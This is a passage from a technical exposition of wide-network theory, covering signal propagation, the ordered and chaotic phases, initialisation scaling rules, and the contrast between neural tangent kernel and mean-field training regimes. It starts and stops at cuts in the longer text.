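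Real networks have no such order, since engineers usually widen all the layers together. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved the result for this case. Their theorem applies to any fixed number of hidden layers with independent Gaussian weights and biases, and the hidden widths may grow at very different rates, such as $n$, $n^2$ and $n^3$. The nonlinearity must be continuous and satisfy

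$$|\phi(u)| \le c + m|u|$$

for some constants $c$ and $m$, which the hyperbolic tangent and the rectifier both do. For any countable set of inputs, the network's output then converges in distribution to a Gaussian process with mean zero, and the covariance recursion gives its kernel. Different outputs of the same network become independent, even though they use the same hidden neurons.

The kernel allows Bayesian inference with an infinitely wide network by ordinary matrix algebra. Matthews and colleagues compared this with sampling from finite Bayesian networks with three hidden layers of 50 neurons. The predictions agreed closely on five of six small datasets. On one of these five, sampling took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds. On the sixth dataset, on the drag of yachts, the predictions differed, and the finite network's were better. In separate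 tests of untrained networks, deeper networks converged more slowly to the Gaussian process.

### The stretch factor

Whether nearby inputs move apart depends on the quantity

$$\chi = g^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi'\big(\sqrt{q^*}\,z\big)^2\right],$$

which is $g^2$ times the mean squared slope of the nonlinearity. Suppose two inputs produce preactivations in one layer that differ by small amounts $u_j$. In the next layer, the preactivations of neuron $i$ differ by $\sum_j W_{ij}\,\phi'(h_j)\,u_j$. This is another sum with random weights, so its mean square is $g^2$ times the average of $\phi'(h_j)^2u_j^2$. For a typical small difference, that equals $\chi$ times the mean square of the $u_j$.

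Gradients grow or shrink by the same factor in the opposite direction. Let $\delta_i^\ell$ be the derivative of the training error with respect to the preactivation of neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$. Backpropagation, the usual way of calculating gradients, starts at the output and applies the chain rule:

$$\delta_j^{\ell-1} = \phi'(h_j^{\ell-1})\sum_i W_{ij}^\ell\,\delta_i^\ell.$$

Backpropagation multiplies gradients by the same weights and slopes. If all layers have the same width, the mean squared gradient is therefore multiplied by $\chi$ at each step back towards the input. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) derived this by assuming that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass, which is strictly false. They tested the prediction on random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons and found good agreement, with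 deviations near $\chi = 1$ that they attributed mainly to finite width.

A hundred layers with $\chi = 0.9$ multiply the mean squared gradient by about 0.00003, and a hundred layers with $\chi = 1.1$ multiply it by about 14,000. The boundary $\chi = 1$ separates two phases:

- **Ordered**, $\chi < 1$: nearby inputs converge, and gradients vanish towards the input.
- **Chaotic**, $\chi > 1$: nearby inputs separate, and gradients explode.

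The gain at the boundary depends on the biases. For the error function, rescaled to have slope one at zero, the mean squared slope is $1/\sqrt{1+\pi q^*}$. With $g^2 = 2$ and no biases, the variance recursion gives $q^* \approx 0.70$, so $\chi \approx 1.12$ and the network is chaotic, but only mildly, because many neurons are on the flatter parts of the curve. Biases with a variance of 0.136 raise $q^*$ to 0.95 and push more neurons onto the flatter parts, which lowers $\chi$ to one. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) gives a critical bias variance of 0.104 for the hyperbolic tangent at $g^2 = 2$.

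### The same boundary in recurrent networks

Random recurrent networks have a closely related boundary. The variance that Moynot and Samuelides derived for their discrete-time network follows the same recursion, with time steps in place of layers, apart from the noise term. In the continuous-time network, a constant random input to each neuron corresponds to the biases. The steady state then satisfies the same equation for $q^*$ and loses stability when $g^2\langle\phi'^2\rangle = 1$, which is again $\chi = 1$. For the hyperbolic tangent without biases or external input, both kinds of network transition at $g = 1$.

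The analogy is limited because a layered network has a finite number of layers, so Poole and colleagues call its behaviour "transient chaos". The condition for chaos also differs, as it depends on the largest eigenvalue of the linearised couplings in a recurrent network but on the root mean square singular value in a layered one. These two numbers agree when the weights are independent. A correlation between opposite couplings shifts the recurrent threshold, but the same correlation within each layer of a deep network does not affect how inputs separate, because a signal passes through each matrix only once.

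For this reason, *Lecture notes* (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, 2026), a course on the statistical physics of neural networks, uses one set of methods to treat deep and recurrent networks together.

### How deep a network can be and still train

In the ordered phase, the difference between two signals shrinks as $\chi^\ell$, or equivalently as $e^{-\ell/\xi}$ with a depth scale of

$$\xi = \frac{1}{|\ln\chi|}.$$

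The depth scale is about 9.5 layers at $\chi = 0.9$ and about 100 at $\chi = 0.99$. In the chaotic phase, the correlation between two inputs approaches a fixed value below one exponentially, with a different depth scale. At the boundary between the ordered and chaotic phases, the depth scale becomes infinite.

Schoenholz and colleagues proposed that a network can learn only if information about its inputs reaches the output and information about errors reaches the early layers. To test this, they trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with $g^2$ between 1 and 4. Networks were trainable up to a depth of about $6\xi$, at which the difference between two signals has shrunk by a factor of about 400. This limit did not obviously depend on the dataset, the training time or the optimiser. At $\chi =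 0.9$, the limit would be about 57 layers. They found the factor of six empirically and did not explain it.

Vanishing gradients and vanishing differences between inputs usually occur together, so these experiments alone cannot show which one prevents training. Dropout helps to separate them. During training, it sets the outputs of a random fraction of the neurons to zero, with a different choice for each input. Even identical inputs then produce different signals, so a correlation of one is no longer a fixed point and the depth scale for correlations is always finite. Gradients can still keep a stable size, but this is not enough for training. Schoenholz and colleagues found that dropping only 1% of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and that the depth scale for correlations predicted this limit well.

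One advantage of the chaotic phase is that random networks in it compute more complicated functions. Poole and colleagues followed a circle of inputs through the layers. In the chaotic phase, the length of the resulting curve grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{\chi}$ per layer, and the curve keeps bending as it stretches. With $\chi = 1.5$, twenty layers would make it about 58 times longer. They proved that with a single hidden layer and a bounded nonlinearity, the length divided by the square root of the width can grow no faster than the square root of the width. But these results describe random networks, and the trainability experiments suggest that very deep networks far inside the chaotic phase are hard to train.

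### Rectifiers and the factor of two

For a rectifier the integrals are simple. It keeps the positive half of a Gaussian distribution and sets the rest to zero, so the mean squared activation is $q/2$. Its slope is one for half the neurons and zero for the others, so the mean squared slope is one half. The two results are

$$q^\ell = \frac{g^2}{2}\,q^{\ell-1} + \sigma_b^2, \qquad \chi = \frac{g^2}{2}.$$

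The critical weight variance is therefore $2/N$. The biases must also be zero, or the signal would grow by $\sigma_b^2$ at every layer and never converge.

Unlike the hyperbolic tangent, the rectifier does not saturate, so nothing corrects a gain that is slightly wrong. Without biases, fifty layers have the following effect:

| Weight variance | Factor per layer | Signal power after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
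| $1/N$ | 0.5 | about $10^{-15}$ of the start |
| $1.9/N$ | 0.95 | 8% |
| $2/N$ | 1 | 100% |
| $2.1/N$ | 1.05 | about 1,150% |

All four variances scale as $1/N$, and for each one, the result does not depend on the width once the width is large. In a deep network, the constant multiplying $1/N$ matters as well as the exponent.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, derived the factor of two and tested it on convolutional networks, in which each neuron receives input from a small patch of an image. With 30 layers, a network with weight variance $2/N$ learned, while one with variance $1/N$ stalled completely. With 22 layers both learned, but the network with variance $2/N$ began to improve earlier. With 14 layers the final error rates were 33.8% and 33.9%. A network of moderate depth can therefore learn with the wrong constant, even though variance $1/N$ reduces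 the signal power by a factor of about four million over 22 layers.

A critical rectifier network keeps the size of a signal, but it does not keep the angles between signals. Lee and colleagues give a closed form for the covariance recursion, first derived by Cho and Saul. Without biases, it becomes

$$c^{\ell} = \frac{1}{\pi}\left[\sqrt{1-c^2} + c\,(\pi - \arccos c)\right], \qquad c = c^{\ell-1}.$$

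Two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one rectifier layer, 0.49 after two and about 0.99 after fifty. These values do not depend on the gain $g$, which rescales both signals equally. The difference between the signals shrinks as a power of the depth instead of exponentially, so rectifier networks can be quite deep before all inputs produce nearly the same signal.

### Layers of different widths

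So far, all layers have had the same width. Now let a layer have $N$ inputs and $M$ outputs. Each output neuron sums $N$ terms in the forward pass, and the gradient at each input neuron sums $M$ terms in the backward pass. So if the nonlinearity is approximately linear, signals keep their size when the weight variance is $1/N$ (one over the fan-in), and gradients keep theirs when it is $1/M$ (one over the fan-out). Both conditions hold only if $M = N$.

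Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, proposed a compromise that sets the weight variance to the inverse of the average of the two widths. The table shows the effect of this and other common rules in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 250 outputs. The factors multiply the mean square per neuron, and the last row applies to rectifiers.

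| Rule | Weight variance | Signal, forward | Gradient, backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/fan-in | 1 | 0.25 |
| Fan-out version | 1/fan-out | 4 | 1 |
| Glorot | 2/(fan-in + fan-out) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| He | 2/fan-in | 1 | 0.25 |

LeCun's rule keeps the size of forward signals stable, while Glorot's compromises between forward signals and backward gradients. Kaiming He and colleagues showed that having to choose between the two directions is mostly harmless. If every layer follows a fan-in rule, the gradient changes by a factor of $M/N$ at each layer. The intermediate widths cancel in the product of these factors, leaving only the ratio of the last width to the first. For a network that widens from 64 to 512 neurons, this ratio is 8 whether the network has 5 layers or 50. They therefore concluded that either a fan-in or a fan-out rule is sufficient on its own, and both worked for all their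 models.

The cancellation occurs because, with a fan-in rule and $\chi = 1$, a layer preserves the expected squared length of the whole gradient vector. A change in width only spreads that squared length over more or fewer neurons.

Neglecting the constant is a more serious error than choosing the wrong fan. Glorot and Bengio pointed out that a common rule of the time drew weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{N}$ and $1/\sqrt{N}$. This distribution has variance $1/(3N)$, so each layer of a linear network reduces the signal power to a third, and five layers reduce it by a factor of 243. Ignoring the width can be worse. Kaiming He and colleagues calculated that in a ten-layer convolutional network whose weights all had a standard deviation of 0.01, regardless of fan-in, gradients near the input would be about 17,000 times smaller than with their own rule.

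### Products of layer matrices

The condition $\chi = 1$ preserves the mean squared length of signals and gradients, but an average can hide large differences between directions. To see these, one needs the matrix that describes how a small change at the input affects the output of a network with $L$ layers:

$$J = D^LW^L\,D^{L-1}W^{L-1}\cdots D^1W^1.$$

This matrix is called the Jacobian. Each diagonal matrix $D^\ell$ contains the slopes $\phi'(h_i^\ell)$. The mean squared singular value of $J$ is $\chi^L$, which equals one at the boundary for any depth.

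Consider first a linear network with Gaussian weights of variance $1/N$, in which every $D^\ell$ is the identity. A single layer has singular values between 0 and 2. For a product of $L$ independent layers, Pennington and colleagues give the largest squared singular value in the wide limit as

$$s_{\max}^2 = \frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L} \approx eL.$$

The largest singular value is thus about 5.3 for ten layers and 16.5 for a hundred. Since the mean squared singular value remains one, most of the others must be very small. The formula for the full distribution implies that, after a hundred layers, about half of them are below $10^{-14}$. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) describes such a product as an amplifier combined with a projection. The product strongly amplifies a few directions and shrinks the rest almost to zero, so most of the information in an error signal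 never reaches the early layers.

An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths, because it only rotates or reflects. All its singular values are one, and the same holds for a product of any number of orthogonal matrices, because the product is also orthogonal. A Gaussian matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, and these distortions accumulate in a product of many such matrices. Random orthogonal weights still obey the $1/N$ rule, since each row has length one and $N$ entries, which makes the mean squared entry exactly $1/N$. However, the weights in a layer are no longer independent.

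In a nonlinear network, the slopes in $D^\ell$ also distort signals. Pennington and colleagues calculated the effect for nonlinearities whose slope is either zero or one. If a fraction $p$ of the neurons have slope one, the variance of the squared singular values at the critical point is approximately

$$\frac{L}{p}\ \text{ for Gaussian weights}, \qquad \frac{1-p}{p}\,L\ \text{ for orthogonal weights}.$$

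For rectifiers $p$ is always one half, so orthogonal weights reduce this variance only from $2L$ to $L$. The hard hyperbolic tangent equals its input between $-1$ and $1$ and is constant outside that range. If its typical preactivations are about 0.4, $p$ is about 0.99, and orthogonal weights reduce the variance over a hundred layers from about 100 to about 1. Orthogonal weights therefore help most when the network is nearly linear at initialisation.

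This affects how fast networks learn. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* found that the training time of deep linear networks on MNIST increased with depth for scaled weights with independent random entries, but not for orthogonal weights. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (2020) proved that deep linear networks converge faster from orthogonal weights than from Gaussian ones. Pennington and colleagues trained nonlinear networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons on CIFAR-10, all initialised at $\chi = 1$. Hyperbolic tangent networks with orthogonal weights and $g^2 = 1.05$ learned several orders of magnitude faster than rectifier networks. At $g^2 = 2$, where the hyperbolic tangent is far from linear, orthogonal weights made little difference.

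However, training was fastest and accuracy on new images highest when $q^*$ was small but nonzero, not when the network was as linear as possible at the start. The same value of $q^*$ also best kept the singular values close together as the weights changed.

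## Two scalings of the output layer: one over root N and one over N

The output weights of a wide network can be of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ or $1/N$, but training noticeably changes the hidden activations only with $1/N$.

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show why. Let its output for an input $x$ be

$$f(x) = s\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\phi(h_i(x)), \qquad h_i(x) = w_i\cdot x.$$

The input dimension is fixed, and the output weights $a_i$ and the entries of the hidden weight vectors $w_i$ start as independent random numbers of order one with mean zero, so the preactivations are also of order one. The width $N$ appears only in the prefactor $s$, which is either $1/\sqrt{N}$ or $1/N$.

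### A multiplier and an initial variance

To give the output weights a size of $1/\sqrt{N}$, one can either draw weights $v_i$ with variance $1/N$ and use $f = \sum_i v_i\,\phi(h_i)$, or draw weights $a_i$ with variance one and multiply the sum by $1/\sqrt{N}$. Since $v_i = a_i/\sqrt{N}$, both networks compute the same function before training, and in the wide limit this function is a Gaussian process.

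Gradient descent changes them by different amounts. Take one training example with input $x_0$ and target $y_0$, let $e = y_0 - f(x_0)$ be the error, and minimise $e^2/2$ with learning rate $\eta$. One step gives

$$\Delta v_i = \eta\, e\,\phi(h_i) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta a_i = \frac{\eta\, e\,\phi(h_i)}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

In the second network, each activation is multiplied by $a_i/\sqrt{N}$, which changes by $\eta\,e\,\phi(h_i)/N$ in a gradient step. The $1/\sqrt{N}$ multiplier therefore makes the step N times smaller than in the first network, which has no multiplier. At a width of 10,000, a learning rate of order one would change each $v_i$ in the first network by about a hundred times its initial size, and the output would move by an amount of order N. The first network thus needs a learning rate of order $1/N$.

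Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, use multipliers in every layer. They remark that their learning rate of 1.0 gives similar behaviour to a rate of 0.01 in a conventional network of width 100, so the two rates differ by the same factor of N. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, show more generally that training is unchanged if one divides a layer's multiplier by $c$ and multiplies its initial weights by $c$ and its learning rate by $c^2$. A multiplier is thus equivalent to smaller initial weights and a separate learning rate for that layer.

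The difference remains when all layers share one learning rate. Suppose the output weights have variance $1/N$ and no multiplier, and the common rate is of order $1/N$. The gradient for each hidden weight is of order $N^{-1/2}$, so each hidden weight moves by order $N^{-3/2}$, and together these changes move the output by order $1/N$. In the limit, only the output weights of this shallow network contribute to learning, whereas both layers contribute with the multiplier. The rest of the comparison uses multipliers.

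### One step with a prefactor of one over root N

For a general prefactor, one step of gradient descent gives

$$\Delta a_i = \eta\, e\, s\,\phi(h_i(x_0)), \qquad \Delta h_i(x) = \eta\, e\, s\, a_i\,\phi'(h_i(x_0))\,(x_0\cdot x).$$

With $s = 1/\sqrt{N}$ and a learning rate of order one, both changes are of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, or about 0.01 at a width of 10,000. The activations $\phi(h_i)$ change by an amount of the same order.

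To first order, the output changes by

$$\Delta f(x) = \eta\, e\, s^2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\phi(h_i(x_0))\,\phi(h_i(x)) + a_i^2\,\phi'(h_i(x_0))\,\phi'(h_i(x))\,(x_0\cdot x)\Big].$$

The prefactor $s$ appears twice, once from the gradient and once from the output. Since $s^2 = 1/N$, the sum becomes an average over neurons, which is of order one. On the training input, where $x = x_0$, every term is a square, so the $N$ contributions of about $1/N$ each add up to order one without canceling. If changes of the same size had random signs, they would move the output by only about 0.01 at a width of 10,000.

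A learning rate $\eta$ large enough to change each activation of this network by order one would make the output change too much. $\eta$ would have to be of order $\sqrt{N}$, and the output would then move by about $\sqrt{N}$ in a single step.

### One step with a prefactor of one over N

If $s = 1/N$ and the learning rate is still of order one, the output moves by only about $1/N$ per step. Theorists therefore multiply the learning rate by N. The two changes become

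$$\Delta a_i = \eta\, e\,\phi(h_i(x_0)), \qquad \Delta h_i(x) = \eta\, e\, a_i\,\phi'(h_i(x_0))\,(x_0\cdot x),$$

with no power of N left. Every neuron moves by an amount of order one, and so does the output, which is an average over neurons.

The first-order formula predicts the same change in the output as before, because $\eta N \times 1/N^2$ equals $\eta/N$. But this formula assumes small changes, and the changes are no longer small. Consider rectifier neurons with standard Gaussian weights, an input of length one, $\eta = 1$ and an initial error of $e = 1$. A neuron is active if its preactivation is positive. At a width of 10,000, the expected results of one step are:

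| Quantity | Prefactor $1/\sqrt{N}$ | Prefactor $1/N$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1 | 10,000 |
| Typical change in an active neuron's preactivation | 0.01 | 1 |
| Active neurons that become inactive | 0.3% | 25% |
| Change in the output | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| Average in the square brackets, before the step | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average in the square brackets, after the step | 1.0 | 1.8 |

With the prefactor $1/\sqrt{N}$, the network responds to further training almost exactly as it did before the first step. With $1/N$, its response to the next error nearly doubles, so predicting the second step requires working out how the first step changed the neurons.

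Yang and Hu describe the hidden layer by its feature kernel, the average over neurons of $\phi(h_i(x))\,\phi(h_i(x'))$ for two inputs $x$ and $x'$. In the large-$N$ limit, training leaves this kernel unchanged with the prefactor $1/\sqrt{N}$ but generally changes it with $1/N$. Engineers often train a network on one task, then keep the hidden layer fixed and fit new output weights for another task. The result depends on the hidden layer only through the feature kernel, so in the $1/\sqrt{N}$ limit a hidden layer trained on the first task is no better than a random one.

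### The output before training

The initial output is a sum of N terms with random signs, so its typical size is $s\sqrt{N}$. With $s = 1/\sqrt{N}$, the output is Gaussian with a standard deviation of order one, which is 0.71 in the rectifier example. With $s = 1/N$, the standard deviation in that example is about 0.007 at a width of 10,000, and the output is zero in the limit.

Training with $1/\sqrt{N}$ therefore has to remove a random function as well as learn the target. Some of that function remains on inputs outside the training set, so networks with different initial weights make different predictions after training, at any width. With $1/N$, the predictions in the limit are the same for almost every draw of the weights.

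The initial output does not cause the difference in learning, however. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) make it exactly zero by creating the hidden neurons in pairs with equal hidden weights and opposite output weights. With a prefactor of $1/\sqrt{N}$, the activations of a wide network still barely change during training.

### The kernel limit

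The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how a training step on one input affects the output on another. It is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to all parameters $\theta_p$:

$$K(x,x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

For the shallow network with prefactor $1/\sqrt{N}$, this is the average in the square brackets above. If the output weights have variance one, it tends to

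$$K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(h(x))\,\phi(h(x'))\big] + (x\cdot x')\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(h(x))\,\phi'(h(x'))\big],$$

where the expectations are over the random hidden weights. The first term comes from training the output weights and the second from training the hidden weights. For rectifiers and inputs of length one, the kernel depends only on the angle between the inputs. It is 1 for identical inputs, 0.47 at 60 degrees, 0.16 at 90 degrees and 0 for opposite inputs. A step that raises the output by 1 on one input therefore raises it by 0.47 on an input 60 degrees away.

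Jacot and colleagues proved two results for networks of any fixed depth, taking the hidden widths to infinity one after another. At initialisation, the NTK converges to a kernel that does not depend on the draw of the weights. During training, it stays at this value over any fixed period, as long as the total size of the errors over that period remains bounded. Their theorem on training requires a nonlinearity with a bounded second derivative, which excludes the rectifier, although they thought the condition unnecessary and used rectifiers in their experiments. In a deep network without biases, the kernel follows from a recursion,

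$$K^{\ell+1} = D^{\ell}K^{\ell} + Q^{\ell},$$

where $K^\ell$ is the kernel for the preactivations of layer $\ell$, $Q^\ell$ is the average product of that layer's activations for the two inputs, and $D^\ell$ is the average product of its slopes.

A fixed kernel turns training into a linear problem. With P training examples, squared error and very small steps, the output on any input obeys

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P} K(x,x_k)\,\big(y_k - f(x_k)\big).$$

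The errors on the training set split into independent components, one for each eigenvector of the matrix with entries $K(x_j,x_k)/P$, and a component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$. For 512 images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first component, which is close to a constant function, decays over about 22 units of time, and the next two over about 900 and 1,300. They suggest that these different decay rates are one reason stopping training early can help, since the slowest components are often mostly noise.

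If the kernel matrix is invertible, training ends at

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)^{T}\mathbf{K}^{-1}(y - f_0),$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ contains the kernel values between training inputs, $k(x)$ contains those between $x$ and each training input, and $y$ and the last $f_0$ are the vectors of targets and initial outputs on the training set. The average of this over initial weights is $k(x)^{T}\mathbf{K}^{-1}y$. This is kernel regression, an older statistical method that predicts a value for a new input from its similarity to each training example. The network fits the training data exactly, and what remains of its random initial output vanishes on the training inputs. Jacot and colleagues proved that the matrix is invertible for distinct inputs of length one if the network has at least one hidden layer and its nonlinearity is not a polynomial.

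A network can fit any data while its weights hardly change, because training moves them in the direction that changes the output fastest. The weights form a vector of length about $\sqrt{N}$, and training moves it by a distance of order one. At a width of 10,000, this is a relative change of about 1%.

Jacot and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers for 200 steps at widths of 500 and 10,000. The narrower network's kernel grew noticeably, while the wider network's kernel stayed almost fixed.

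### The mean-field limit of training

With the prefactor $1/N$, the output is an average over neurons. It therefore depends only on how the neurons' weights are distributed, and not on which neuron has which weights. Let $\theta = (a,w)$ stand for the weights of one neuron and $\rho_t(\theta)$ for their distribution at time $t$. In the limit,

$$f_t(x) = \int a\,\phi(w\cdot x)\,\rho_t(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

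Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, showed that training changes this distribution according to a partial differential equation. Up to the choice of the unit of time, it is

$$\frac{\partial\rho_t}{\partial t} = \nabla_\theta\cdot\big(\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\big), \qquad \Psi(\theta;\rho_t) = -\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f_t(x))\,a\,\phi(w\cdot x)\big],$$

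where the expectation is over the data. The equation has the form of a conservation law for a fluid of neurons. Each neuron moves downhill on the potential $\Psi$, which is low where the neuron's own output correlates with the network's remaining error. Neurons influence one another only through $f_t$. As training reduces the error, the potential changes for all of them.

Three other groups independently derived the same limit in 2018: Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, and Chizat and Bach (*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*). Like Mei and colleagues, Chizat and Bach multiply the gradient by the number of neurons, which has the same effect as the learning rate of order N in the one-step calculation.

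Mei and colleagues also bounded the error at finite width. If each neuron has D parameters, each training example is used only once, and the step size is small enough, the difference between the simulated network and the equation is of order $\sqrt{D/N}$, apart from a logarithmic correction. The constant in this bound grows exponentially with training time, so the guarantee is useful only if learning is fast. Their simulations used 800 neurons. In one, the network had to distinguish two Gaussian clouds of points in 40 dimensions with the same centre and different spreads. The distribution of weight lengths closely matched the prediction throughout training.

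Training can fail to find the best network even though the squared error is a convex function of the distribution $\rho$. Mei and colleagues compare the neurons to particles of a gas, which have to move continuously and cannot jump to a distant region where the error would be lower. They constructed an example with an unusual nonlinearity in which one size of initial weights led to a low error and another to a high one, and the equation predicted both results.

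Chizat and Bach found conditions under which this does not happen. If the initial weights are spread widely enough, the loss is convex, and the neuron's output scales suitably with its weights, then the distribution, if it converges, converges to a global minimum. The theorem gives no convergence rate and no bound on how many neurons are enough. In their simulations the number was small. When the target was a network with 4 hidden neurons, training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100.

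Adding random noise and a penalty on large weights to each training step also guarantees convergence. Mei and colleagues proved that training then comes close to the best possible error in a time that does not depend on the width, though it may grow exponentially with D. Huang and Deng (2026) caution in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that this artificial noise is equally strong in all directions, unlike the noise from training on random batches of data, so such results do not directly describe ordinary training.

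### Prefactors between the two

Now let the prefactor be $N^{-p}$, with $p$ between one half and one. The first-order formula shows that the output moves by order one if the learning rate is of order $N^{2p-1}$. Each activation then moves by

$$N^{2p-1}\times N^{-p} = N^{p-1}.$$

The table gives the orders of magnitude, with values for a width of 10,000 in brackets.

| Prefactor | Learning rate | Initial output | Change in each activation |
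|---|---|---|---|
| $N^{-1/2}$ | $1$ | $1$ | $N^{-1/2}$ (0.01) |
| $N^{-3/4}$ | $N^{1/2}$ (100) | $N^{-1/4}$ (0.1) | $N^{-1/4}$ (0.1) |
| $N^{-1}$ | $N$ (10,000) | $N^{-1/2}$ (0.01) | $1$ |

For every exponent below one, in the limit, the activations do not change during training, which becomes kernel regression with the same NTK as before. The only difference from $p = 1/2$ is that the initial output vanishes, so the random part of the prediction disappears. Yang and Hu proved for a wide class of networks that a zero initial output is necessary for feature learning in the limit, but these exponents show that it is not sufficient.

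The range cannot extend further in either direction. For $p$ below one half, the initial output grows without bound as $N$ increases. For $p$ above one, $N^{-p}$ times a sum of $N$ terms of order one tends to zero, so the network could fit a target only if its weights or activations grew with the width.

Convergence to the kernel regime can be extremely slow when the exponent is close to one. At $p = 0.9$, each activation changes by about $N^{-0.1}$, which is 0.4 at a width of 10,000 and falls to 0.01 only at a width of $10^{20}$. Such a network becomes a kernel method in the infinite-width limit, but it learns features at any realistic width.

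### Lazy training is a matter of scale

Chizat and colleagues call training lazy if a model behaves throughout like its linear approximation around the initial weights. They argued that the scale of the output causes this, rather than the number of parameters. The number of parameters had seemed a natural explanation because several proofs had shown that very wide networks train lazily.

If a smooth model's output is zero at the start and is multiplied by a large number $\alpha$, a given change in the weights has $\alpha$ times the effect, so the weights need to move only $1/\alpha$ as far to reach the target. The model's derivatives barely change over such a short distance. Chizat and colleagues proved that if the learning rate is also divided by $\alpha^2$, then over a fixed training time both the distance the weights move and the difference between the model's output and that of its linear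 approximation are of order $1/\alpha$. The proof does not involve width, and the model need not be a neural network.

Width comes in through the prefactor. A network with prefactor $1/\sqrt{N}$ is the same as one with prefactor $1/N$ whose output is multiplied by $\alpha = \sqrt{N}$. Widening it from 100 to 10,000 neurons raises this multiplier from 10 to 100. For a shallow network with prefactor $s$, Chizat and colleagues bound the departure from lazy training by a quantity of order

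$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{Ns}.$$

This vanishes whenever $Ns$ grows without bound, which again covers every exponent below one.

Simon and colleagues repeated one of their experiments at a fixed width of 200, with prefactor $\alpha/N$. They trained the network to imitate another network with three hidden neurons. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the neurons' weights grew considerably and gathered around the target network's three directions. At $\alpha = 30$, the weights hardly moved, although the error still fell. A prefactor of $1/\sqrt{N}$ corresponds to $\alpha \approx 14$ at this width.

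Width and laziness are still connected in practice. The usual initialisation gives the output weights variance $1/N$, like all the other weights, so widening a network in the usual way also increases its output scale in this sense. Chizat and colleagues accept that such networks become lazy when they are wide enough, but claim that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

### Which regime performs better

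Chizat and colleagues compared the two prefactors on inputs with 100 dimensions, again with a target network of three hidden neurons. As the width increased, the test error stayed close to zero with $1/N$, but the network with $1/\sqrt{N}$ generalised poorly. This is probably because a neuron that can move can turn towards one of the three relevant directions, whereas a lazy network has to approximate them with its initial random directions. In 100 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any given one is typically only about 0.1.

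They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They produced lazy training by multiplying the networks' output by ten million, and made the networks several times wider because width usually improves accuracy.

| Network | Test accuracy, standard training | Test accuracy, lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 8 times the usual width | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, 7 times the usual width | 91.0% | 56.7% |

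Fixed features probably account for only part of the gaps of 28 and 34 percentage points. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their own training data, so they had not finished fitting it. Chizat and colleagues attribute this low training accuracy to a poorly conditioned linear problem, in which some components of the error decay extremely slowly. They also cite a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%, and two other methods with fixed features that reached 82.3% and 84.2%. Standard training beats the best of these by about 6 or 7 points.

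Recent work mostly treats the kernel limit as a solvable special case and the feature-learning limit as the better model of real networks. According to Simon and colleagues, researchers now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features, while linearised networks often lead to overestimates of how much data a real network needs. Huang and Deng describe the kernel limit as analytically elegant but unable to capture how representations adapt to data. They add that whether the change between the two regimes is a sharp phase transition depends on the model.

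The kernel limit is still useful where its assumptions roughly hold. Simon and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which means adapting a trained model to a new task, takes place close to the linearised regime. The features come from the earlier training, so the NTK at the start of fine-tuning differs from that of a random network.

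## Which scalings let every layer of a deep network learn

A deep network has N × N weight matrices between its hidden layers. A network with one hidden layer has none, so the choice between the two output prefactors does not determine how large these weights should be at initialization or what learning rate they should have.

Yang and Hu show the difficulty with a linear network that has two hidden layers. The matrix $W$ between them and the row of output weights $V$ both have variance $1/N$, and only $W$ learns. Let $h$ be the vector of first-layer activations, which are of order one, and $e$ the error. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta N^{-c}$ changes the second hidden layer and the output by

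$$\Delta W\,h = \eta N^{-c}\,e\,|h|^2\,V^{T}, \qquad V\Delta W\,h = \eta N^{-c}\,e\,|V|^2|h|^2.$$

Since $|h|^2$ is about $N$ and $|V|^2$ is about one, the output moves by order $N^{1-c}$, so $c$ must be at least one. With $c = 1$, each neuron in the second hidden layer moves by about $N^{-1/2}$, the size of one output weight. A larger learning rate would make the output explode before the hidden layer had moved much.

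### Three sets of exponents

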